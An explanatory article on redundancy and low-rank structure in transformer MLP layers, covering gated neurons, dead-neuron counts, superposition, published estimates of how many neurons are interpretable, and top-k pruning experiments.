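# Redundancy and low-rank structure in transformer MLP layers

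## What MLP layers compute and what redundancy and low rank mean

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of numbers, and updates those vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, process each token's vector separately. Both types of layer read these vectors, known as the residual stream, and add their results to them. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts each vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

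Most of a transformer's weights are in its MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put the share at two-thirds, with about 8d² weights in each MLP layer and 4d² in each attention layer, where d is the dimension of the residual stream. Researchers disagree about how many of the MLP layers' hidden units (neurons) do distinct work, and part of the disagreement is over terminology. A layer has redundancy if removing some of its neurons would barely change its output. It has low rank if a few directions account for nearly everything it does. A layer can have one property without the other, and each term covers several situations that require different measurements.

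### One token through an MLP layer

The plain version of the layer has two weight matrices and a simple nonlinear function f between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xW_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}}$$

GPT-2 has d = 768 and 3,072 neurons per layer, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). The layer multiplies a token's vector x, which has 768 numbers, by W_in. This gives 3,072 numbers, one per neuron, each measuring how well x matches that neuron's input weights. The layer then applies the function f to each number separately to get the neurons' activations. ReLU, the simplest choice of f, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged; GELU, which GPT-2 uses, is a smoothed version. Multiplying the activations by W_out gives 768 numbers,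 which the layer adds to the residual stream.

The last multiplication is easier to think about as a sum. Write a_i for the activation of neuron i and v_i for the i-th row of W_out. Then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\,v_i + b_{\text{out}}$$

The output vector v_i is the same for every token, and the neuron only scales it by its activation a_i. Geva and colleagues therefore rank neurons on a given token by |a_i| times the length of v_i. This ranking can differ a lot from one by activation alone. For example, a neuron with activation 0.1 and an output vector of length 20 adds a longer vector to the layer's output than one with activation 1 and an output vector of length 1.

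Most current models use a gated layer instead. The commonest variant is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) lists for Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

Here SiLU(z) is z times the logistic function of z, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights, which produce a gate value g_i and an up value u_i. Its activation is a_i = SiLU(g_i)·u_i. The layer's output is still the sum of fixed output vectors v_i weighted by these activations, but each v_i is now a row of W_down. For example, if g = 2 and u = −1.5, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −2.64. With an output vector of (0.5, −1), the neuron adds about (−1.32, 2.64) to the residual stream.

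A gated neuron can push its output vector in either direction because its activation can be negative, while a ReLU neuron is either off or positive. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the gate and up values can each have either sign, and that some of the four resulting combinations have quite different functions. SiLU never drops below about −0.28, so a large activation usually means the gate is open, in which case the sign of the up value determines the sign of the activation. Many analysts treat the two signs as separate units, called poles. This gives twice as many poles as neurons, so counts from two papers may not be directly comparable.

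*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced SwiGLU, which uses three weight matrices instead of two. To keep the number of weights the same, the paper cut the width by a third, from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 at d = 768. Held-out log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. Gated layers have since varied in width, from 2.4 to 5 times the width of the residual stream in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026). Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each of 36 layers, or 442,368 in all, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a catalogue of the effects of pushing each one alone. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, each of which uses the same formula.

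### Variance, singular values, principal components and ablation

Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 4. The mean is 2 and every value is 2 away from it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 4. A formula that predicts the activations with an average squared error of 1 explains 75 percent of the variance.

The activations of two neurons on a token can be plotted as a point in a plane. If neuron B always has twice the activation of neuron A, points such as (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) fall on one line. Principal component analysis finds such lines. The top component is the direction along which the points vary most, the next is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Here the second component has zero variance, so the activations of the two neurons vary along only one dimension.

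Every matrix acts as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and its singular values are the stretch factors. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.01 has rank 2, yet 99.999 percent of its squared size lies in one direction. Real networks produce many such tiny values, which is why *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) measures activations by stable rank, one of several alternatives to rank that give small singular values little weight.

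Finding out whether the model uses a direction requires ablation, because none of these quantities shows it. This means replacing an activation with zero, a mean, or a value from another input, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much the output or the loss changes. A direction can have large variance but no effect on the prediction, or small variance but a large effect.

### Four kinds of redundancy

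The simplest kind of redundant neuron is one that never fires, and such neurons seem to be rare in current language models. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) counted the neurons whose activation was positive at least once over a body of text. They found 99.9 percent in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 100 percent in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This is a weak test, since a randomly initialised transformer also scored 100 percent. In a harder version, they counted only neurons that were among the ten strongest on at least one token, and still found 98.4 percent for Gemma and 99.2 percent for Llama.

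Another neuron may fire often and still duplicate its neighbour. If a_2 = c·a_1 on every token, then

$$a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 = a_1(v_1 + c\,v_2)$$

and one neuron with output vector v_1 + c·v_2 replaces both without any error. The output vectors need not resemble each other for this to work. Note that simply deleting neuron 2 does change the output, because its contribution c·a_1·v_2 disappears. Ablating neurons one at a time can therefore miss duplicates; one has to merge them.

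A neuron can also be unique and useful only on some inputs. In the 16-layer ReLU model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. Weak activations may be dispensable too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by 2.9 percent. A neuron near zero on one token may be essential on the next, so this result does not mean that 92 percent of the neurons could be removed permanently.

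Finally, a neuron may have no part in a particular task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The rest are redundant for verb agreement but may be used for other tasks, such as answering chemistry questions. Neurons that are redundant in this way can be permanently removed if the model will only be used for one task. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) scores neurons by their selectivity for a task and removes the bottom 5 to 35 percent, deleting each neuron's gate weights, up weights and output vector.

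### Four places where low rank can occur

Low rank in the weights is a property of W_in or W_out alone and does not depend on the input. *HyperMLP* (2026) explains how the effect differs between the two matrices. If W_out has rank r, all of the layer's outputs lie in one fixed r-dimensional subspace. If W_in has rank r, the layer responds to only r combinations of the input's coordinates, but its outputs are not confined to such a subspace. In practice, both matrices can have full rank, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports full rank for both of the MLP matrices it examined.

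The hidden activations can have a different rank from W_in, because the nonlinearity is applied after W_in. For example, if three ReLU neurons with thresholds 0, 1 and 2 all read the same number x, their activations for x = 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). These vectors are linearly independent, so one input dimension has become three activation dimensions. Full-rank weights can also give low-rank activations if the tokens vary in few directions.

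The layer's output is the activations times W_out, so its rank cannot exceed the rank of either matrix or the model's width d. GPT-2 has 3,072 output vectors per layer, each with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 of them must be linear combinations of the others, however different the neurons' functions are.

Published findings on the rank of layer outputs can be compatible, though they appear to conflict. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) and *Lillama* (2024) both describe current models as having high-rank weights and low-rank features, meaning the outputs of linear layers on real text. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that every singular value of the MLP output exceeds 1 percent of the largest, while only 74.7 percent do for the attention output. Variance scales with the square of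 the singular value, so a direction at 1 percent of the largest has 0.01 percent as much variance. A layer could therefore have every singular value above that threshold and still have nearly all its variance in a few directions.

The last place where a layer can be low-rank is the part of its output that one task uses. Later computation reads the residual stream along particular readout directions, and anything the layer writes at right angles to them has no effect on that reading. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) gives an example from small transformers that learn addition modulo 97. Any function of numbers modulo 97 is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a few frequencies dominate the transformer's logits but not the MLP's own representations. The layer would therefore look low-rank if we measured only the logits, but not if we measured its activations.

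### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French", though Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admit in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. They define superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are almost at right angles. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, the features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. In their experiments, a purely linear model with m dimensions kept the m most important features and dropped the rest. With a ReLU added to the output, the model stored extra features when each feature was rarely active, and the ReLU filtered out the interference.

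A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls the best-known example from early work on an image model, a neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron that superposition may explain, but it can also arise without superposition. For example, if two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons and the directions are orthogonal. The things a neuron responds to may also turn out to be related. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a Llama neuron that contributes to prompts about a password cracker and about a Gospel author. It promotes the word "John" on both, since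 the password cracker is called John the Ripper.

Superposition can also exist without polysemantic neurons. If 3,072 neurons each had a single function, their output vectors would still have to share the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a similar position, expecting such compression in the stream but not among the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, hold the more traditional view that neurons are polysemantic because of superposition. Cammarata rejects that explanation even for the early image model.

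### Three layers of four neurons

Three miniature layers show how far the counts can come apart. Each has four neurons and writes into a residual stream of four dimensions.

In the duplicate layer, neurons 1 and 2 both fire with strength 1 on tokens that have property P, and neurons 3 and 4 do the same for property Q. The four neurons' output vectors, v_1 to v_4, point along different axes. Since the activations satisfy a_1 = a_2 and a_3 = a_4, the output is always a_1(v_1 + v_2) + a_3(v_3 + v_4). Two neurons with output vectors v_1 + v_2 and v_3 + v_4 could therefore produce the same output. The activations and the output both vary in only two dimensions, although W_out has rank 4.

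In the one-line layer, neuron i receives the number x_i, and its activation a_i is x_i if x_i is positive and 0 otherwise. All four neurons have the same output vector u, so the layer adds (a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4)u. The activations span four dimensions, but the output spans only one. Even so, a single neuron that receives the sum of the inputs can't replace the four. On the input (1, −1, 0, 0), the four neurons add u, while the single neuron receives zero and adds nothing.

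The shared layer represents each feature with a pair of neurons. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so they represent no more features than they would individually, but four neurons form six pairs. Suppose each of six features activates its own pair with strength 1, and the output vectors again lie along four axes. Each neuron then serves three features. A later layer can recover the feature of neurons 1 and 2 by computing ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 1), which is 1 for that feature and 0 for the other five. This works when only one feature is present at a time. If the features {1, 2} and {3, 4} occur together, all four neurons fire and all six readouts give 1.

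The shared layer's activations for the six features span four dimensions. Across the six patterns and a token with no feature, three principal components each account for 29 percent of the variance, and a fourth accounts for 12.5 percent.

| Layer | Neurons after merging duplicates | Activation dimensions | Output dimensions | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One-line | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
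| Shared | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A token with property P alone activates two of the four neurons in the duplicate layer, and a token with a single feature activates two of the four in the shared layer, so counting active neurons would not distinguish the two layers. Removing neuron 2 does distinguish them. The duplicate layer loses nothing once neuron 1 also writes neuron 2's output vector, while the shared layer loses three of its six readouts.

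## Counting the neurons that fire and the neurons that can be described

The simplest way to measure an MLP layer is to count how often its neurons fire. An analyst runs the model over a corpus and records the share of tokens on which each neuron's activation passes some threshold. Neurons that never pass it are called dead, and the others range from firing rarely to firing often. The counts depend heavily on the corpus, the threshold and the treatment of negative activations, so a published count means little without all three.

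### Choosing a corpus, a threshold and a sign convention

A small corpus can make neurons that rarely fire look dead. If a neuron fires on one token in a million, independently, it has a 37 percent chance of not firing in a million tokens. In practice the chance is higher, because words on the same subject tend to appear close together. As a rule of thumb, if a neuron hasn't fired in N tokens, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its firing rate is about 3 in N.

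The kind of text matters as well as the amount. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a corpus of English novels it would look like a dialogue neuron, and a neuron that responded only to Korean would look dead. In a mixture of experts, the frequency also depends on which tokens are counted, because a neuron runs only on those the router sends to its expert. If the expert receives 3 percent of all tokens and the neuron fires on a fifth of those, it fires on 20 percent of the expert's tokens but 0.6 percent of all tokens.

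If a neuron's activation is about 0.02 on most tokens and 5 on one token in a thousand, it fires on most tokens with a threshold of 0.01 but rarely with a threshold of 1. In a gated layer, any fixed threshold on the activation is largely arbitrary, because multiplying a neuron's up weights by ten and dividing its output vector by ten makes the activation ten times as large without changing the function the layer computes. This rescaling doesn't affect a threshold on the length of the vector that the neuron adds, which is |a_i| times the length of v_i.

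Percentile thresholds are also popular. Tigges and colleagues treat activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd as strong, which lets them compare a neuron's strong firings with its weak ones. But by that definition every neuron fires strongly on about 6 percent of tokens, so percentile thresholds can't be used to count dead or frequently firing neurons.

The sign convention determines whether an activation of −3 counts as firing. For a gated neuron it probably should, since the neuron still adds a long vector, but in the opposite direction. For example, Shone and Dunlap report that the gate of the Llama neuron that promotes "John" is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so counting only positive activations would miss its main function. Counting positive and negative activations separately avoids this, and also reveals neurons that fire often with one sign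 and almost never with the other.

After measuring how often each neuron fires, the analyst should look at the whole distribution of frequencies. The average frequency across neurons adds no information beyond the average share of the layer that is active on a token, because the two are always equal. For example, the average is 20 percent both when every neuron fires on 20 percent of tokens and when a fifth of the neurons always fire and the rest never fire.

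### Dead neurons

A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero when its input is negative, so identifying the neurons in a ReLU layer that are never active requires no threshold. A neuron whose input is negative on every training example can stay inactive, because the slope of ReLU is zero for negative inputs and gradient descent gets no signal to change the neuron's weights.

The best-known count is in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), which covers OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The paper counts a neuron as dead if it never activated on a large and varied collection of text. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the neurons were dead. Larger models had more dead neurons.

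GELU and SiLU don't output exactly zero for negative inputs. GELU(−3) is about −0.004 and SiLU(−3) is about −0.14, and in a gated layer the up value multiplies this small number. With SiLU, a gate value of −3 and an up value of −5 give an activation of +0.71, although the gate is nominally closed. Almost no neuron in these layers is ever strictly off. The analyst therefore has to set a threshold, for example by treating a neuron's contribution as zero if its vector never exceeds a thousandth of the length of the layer's output.

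For the same reason, almost any gated neuron would pass the weaker of the two tests that Ye and colleagues ran on Gemma and Llama, which required only one positive activation in the corpus. Nearly all neurons also passed the stricter test, but the tests covered one middle layer in each model, while the dead neurons in OPT were mostly in early layers. The comparison with OPT therefore doesn't show that gated models have fewer dead neurons overall, though the stuck-neuron mechanism gives some reason to expect it.

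An analyst can delete a truly dead ReLU neuron without changing the model's output on any text resembling the corpus. Deleting a rare neuron that fires once in a million tokens hardly changes the average loss, but it could ruin the prediction on the one token where the neuron fires.

### What a description has to predict

Knowing that a neuron fires on 2 percent of tokens doesn't tell us what it does. Researchers try to describe that in words, and they need a standard for when a description is good enough. Bricken and colleagues set out three conditions for a good breakdown of a layer's activations into features. First, we should be able to say which inputs make a feature active, and that description should hold up on diverse data. Second, we should be able to say what the feature changes in later layers, and that account should fit with the first description. Third, the features together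 should account for a large part of what the layer does, as measured by the loss.

The first two conditions also apply to a single neuron, whose description should predict both when it fires and what it adds. A description can meet one condition and fail the other. According to Shone and Dunlap, an automated description of the "John" neuron's activations, of the kind a lot of earlier research relied on, doesn't mention "John". An analyst who read only that description would not know which token the neuron promotes.

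The third condition applies to the whole layer and is much harder to meet. An analyst could describe every neuron's strongest activations well and still be unable to explain most of the layer's effect, if much of that effect comes from weak activations or combinations of neurons.

### The reported share of interpretable neurons

Published estimates of the share of neurons that are interpretable range from under 2 percent to about 90 percent. Each study used a different criterion, and most tested only the first condition.

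In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried to make neurons more interpretable by changing the activation function. In place of GELU they used a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which multiplies the vector of inputs x, entry by entry, by its own softmax:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest number the largest share. For four neurons with inputs (5, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's share is 0.98, so its activation, the input times the share, is 4.9. With inputs (5, 5, 0, 0), the first two neurons each get just under half, and their activations drop to about 2.5. The function therefore penalises a layer for spreading a feature over several neurons.

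To test the effect, evaluators read text snippets on which a neuron fired heavily, typically 20 per neuron, and recorded whether they could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what the neuron responded to. They rated 600 neurons from models with 1 to 64 layers, half from ordinary models and half from SoLU models, without knowing which were which. They found a clear hypothesis for 35 percent of the neurons from ordinary models and 60 percent of those from SoLU models.

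However, SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalisation step after the activation function fixed this, but the step also rescaled small activations, and the researchers came to suspect that this allowed superposition to return through those activations. If so, the strongest activations became easier to interpret while other features became harder to find, and evaluators who look only at strong activations can't detect the second change.

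The following year, Bricken and colleagues were much more pessimistic about interpreting neurons. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons and scored neurons on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, as Cammarata recalls in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Superposition could explain why training produces such neurons, but Bricken and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't need it.

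In a toy example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its data has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one feature occurs at a time, and each determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training for next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though superposition is impossible with a single on/off neuron. The loss would be the same if the neuron paired A with C or D, so this argument gives no reason to expect the model to group related features. Much of Cammarata's disagreement is about whether real networks do so.

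Also in 2023, OpenAI tried to automate the whole process. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a second step simulated the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the score measured how well the simulated activations matched the real ones. Cammarata, who started the project, says that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The figure for ordinary models a year earlier was 35 percent. The models were different, but the twentyfold gap is more plausibly due to the criterion, because it is far easier to find a hypothesis that seems clear than to write a description that predicts the activations.

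In October 2026, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Since each neuron has two poles, the share of whole neurons with a single job could be much lower. If the poles were independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be different.

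| Source | Model and unit | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU experiments, 2022 | Neurons in models of 1 to 64 layers | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% in ordinary models, 60% with SoLU |
| Bricken and colleagues | 512 neurons in a one-layer model | Rubric from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Neurons in GPT-2 XL | Description predicts activations | About 1.7% |
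| Cammarata | Poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job | About 90% |

The last column can't be read as a trend because the model, the unit, the criterion and the tools for writing descriptions all changed between the third row and the fourth. Cammarata credits both better tools and more modern models, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

The essay also proposes an explanation of why one neuron responds to several things, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends its function to related features, the way a branch grows side branches. The idea goes back to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote before having watched neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history connects these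 parts, though the mixture might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron. Under superposition, the mixture would be arbitrary. Following neurons through training can distinguish the two explanations, and Cammarata says that recursive generalisation has held up in every case so far.

### Testing descriptions against activations

A count of a neuron's "jobs" depends on the counter's judgement. In their study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues tried to rely less on judgement by grouping a neuron's firings by circuit, meaning the earlier neurons that drive the activation and the later neurons that use the output. They call each group a mode. Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

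Most of the neurons Tigges and colleagues examined had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. The rest had a few modes. An appendix discusses a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which an analyst who read only the top few passages would probably miss. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the other passages were random text. That is a good score, but the test is fairly easy, because a description as loose as "American places" might be enough to distinguish passages that activate the Colorado neuron from random text. Only passages about Utah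 or Wyoming would show that it was too broad.

Accuracy of this kind also doesn't carry over to ordinary text, where most neurons rarely fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 percent of 10,000 passages, and a judge is right 95 percent of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 passages where the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about five out of six flags would be false. These errors would matter to someone who wanted to use the neuron as a monitor, but they aren't a reason to reject the description.

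Simulation is harder, because the description has to predict the strength of the activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, put the simulated activations in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. If D is the damage from ablation, R the part of D that the simulation repairs, and C the most that could be repaired in their setup, the score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R}{C}, \qquad C \le D$$

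The result was 73 percent, for tokens on which the neuron was strongly active. This is a percentage of the damage that could be repaired, which may be less than the total. If an ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of this could be repaired, a 73 percent recovery would repair 0.058, or 58 percent of the total damage. Even so, this is stronger evidence than detection, because the simulated activations have to work inside the model. A description that named the right topic but got the tokens wrong would repair little.

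The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This helps check a description based on the corpus passages that make a neuron fire most strongly. If the description only reflected a coincidence among those passages, new text written to fit it would be unlikely to make the neuron fire more strongly than all of them did.

### What a neuron adds

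Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to translate each neuron's contribution to the residual stream into words, then checked whether it expressed one concept or several. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

Because the finding covers only what a neuron contributes at once, it doesn't show that 99 percent of neurons respond to only one kind of input. The "John" neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, which makes it polysemantic by the usual definition, but it adds only the name in both cases. A neuron could also contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without counting as an exception. The result is therefore narrower than Cammarata's 90 percent, and the two figures don't confirm each other, though both favour the view that neurons are readable.

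There is also some evidence that neuron descriptions are good enough to use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their top passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts, and used them to detect harmful text with no further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their output vectors to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. These results would be unlikely if the descriptions were wrong, but Shone and Dunlap could pick the best neurons for each purpose, so the typical neuron may be less useful.

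### Thresholds, weak activations and the choice of text

A sceptic can object that "one job" is too loosely defined to count, because with enough ingenuity one can find something in common between almost any two things. Cammarata now thinks that the old image neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the essay. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single thing, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two, but argues that it matters more why things share a neuron. A better safeguard is probably to test what each description predicts. If the neuron responds to a V shape, it should also fire on other V shapes, and if it doesn't, the description is wrong.

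Weak activations are a more serious difficulty. A neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages, on steam engines and on other technology of the period, so including weak activations lowers the share of poles with one job. Cammarata says they mostly add related things and rarely make a neuron illegible. For strong activations alone, the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97 percent in the sets Cammarata has examined more closely, though these are small. A tool can also make a neuron seem less coherent than it is. When one reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated jobs, it had often missed that the next word was "boat", because it used only the preceding text.

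How much this matters depends on how much of a neuron's effect comes from its weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their downstream effect when strongly active, which fits their finding that the model does almost as well without most of the weak activations. In image models, however, the highest activations accounted for only a small part of a neuron's causal effect, and lower activations often came from very different inputs. The results may differ because the networks are of different kinds or because "highest" was defined differently. An analyst who describes a neuron from its top passages should measure how much of its effect those passages account for.

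The choice of model may also make the neurons look easier to describe than they are. Tigges and colleagues tested a mixture of experts, in which a router sorts the tokens before they reach the expert neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined how selective such neurons are, meaning how few distinct tokens produce their strongest activations. The expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens in place of the router, so much of the selectivity in those models seems to come from the sorting. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was not one of the two, and its routing depends much less on which token it is handling, so the objection may not apply there. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for dense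 and mixture-of-experts models.

The choice of test text also matters. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the point of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text proves little. testingthewaters recommends tests on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and other documents that training has emphasised, and jailbreaks. The post also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would.

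This demand seems fair, and the published results meet it only in part. The agents' synthetic texts go beyond the corpus, but the agents wrote them to activate a known neuron, which is easier than predicting how the model will respond to a strange prompt. The experiments on harmful text are closer to the jailbreak case. Neither covers patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, where a neuron might well take on a function that its usual description doesn't mention.

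Other researchers doubt that the findings change much, even if they are correct. *Media Monitor* reports reactions that MIT Technology Review collected in October 2026. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how a top model works, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

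Potts's criticism was more apt in October than it is now, because Tigges and colleagues published their experiments three weeks later. But they worked on a different model, so the 90 percent figure for Qwen3-32B still rests on Cammarata's preliminary audits. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test that figure. More experiments of this kind would not answer Hilton, whose 0.01 percent refers to something else. A researcher can know what each neuron responds to and adds without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

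## Measuring how many neurons a model needs on each token

Top-k pruning directly measures how many neurons a model needs at once. On each token, it keeps only the k most strongly active neurons in a layer and sets the rest to zero, and we then check how much worse the model's predictions get. If they barely get worse, the other neurons were redundant on those tokens, though the model may need them on other tokens.

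### Top-k pruning step by step

1. Run the full model on a sample of text and record its average loss.
2. Run it again. In each MLP layer and on each token, rank the neurons by strength.
3. Keep the activations of the top k neurons, set the others to zero, and let the next layer work with the result.
4. Record the new loss, then repeat with other values of k.
5. Report the smallest k for which the loss stays within a fixed budget.

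If L(k) is the loss with k neurons kept and β is the allowed relative rise, the result is

$$k^* = \min\{k : L(k) \le (1+\beta)\,L_{\text{full}}\}$$

It's important to prune all the layers in the same run. Pruning one layer at a time gives that layer an undamaged input, so errors can't build up across layers.

The procedure finds a number of neurons that is enough, but a search through every subset of neurons might find a smaller set that works as well. Two neurons that add 10u and −10u would both rank highly, although together they add nothing. A neuron that adds a short vector could rank low and still matter a lot to a later layer.

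The analyst can rank neurons within each layer or across the whole model. Ranking within layers gives every layer the same k, so some layers may keep more neurons than they need. Ranking across the model avoids this, but it could drop every neuron in a layer whose activations are all below 1 if another layer's activations are between 5 and 10. The ranking can use the size of each neuron's activation or the length of the vector that the neuron adds. Length is safer, because rescaling a neuron's weights can change its activation without changing what the layer computes.

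The budget is the hardest choice to justify. Suppose the full model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). A budget of 2.9 percent then allows the loss to rise by 0.058 nats, which raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 6 percent. In Shazeer's experiments, replacing SwiGLU with ReLU at the same number of weights raised the loss by 2.5 percent, so a 2.9 percent rise is small but not negligible. The budget also limits only the average loss. If the loss rose by 5.8 nats on one token in a hundred and stayed the same on the rest, the model would still meet the budget exactly, even though its predictions on those tokens would be ruined.

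### The experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Tigges and colleagues pruned the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each token, the experts that the router chooses have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping only the 320 most strongly active of these, or 7.8 percent, raised the loss by 2.9 percent. They did not prune the model's shared expert, which processes every token.

The figure of 320 is in line with their percentile thresholds for strong firing. Each neuron passes these thresholds on 6 percent of tokens, so on average about 246 of the 4,096 neurons pass them on any one token. The two sets of neurons won't match exactly, because the thresholds compare a neuron's activation with its own activations on other tokens, while the pruning compares it with other neurons.

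Some weak activations seem to matter for reasoning. Tigges and colleagues restored reasoning with double-negative activations, which occur when the gate value and the up value are both negative. These activations are usually small, so keeping only the strongest activations tends to discard them. A model can therefore stay within a modest loss budget on ordinary text and still get worse at a skill that barely affects the average loss.

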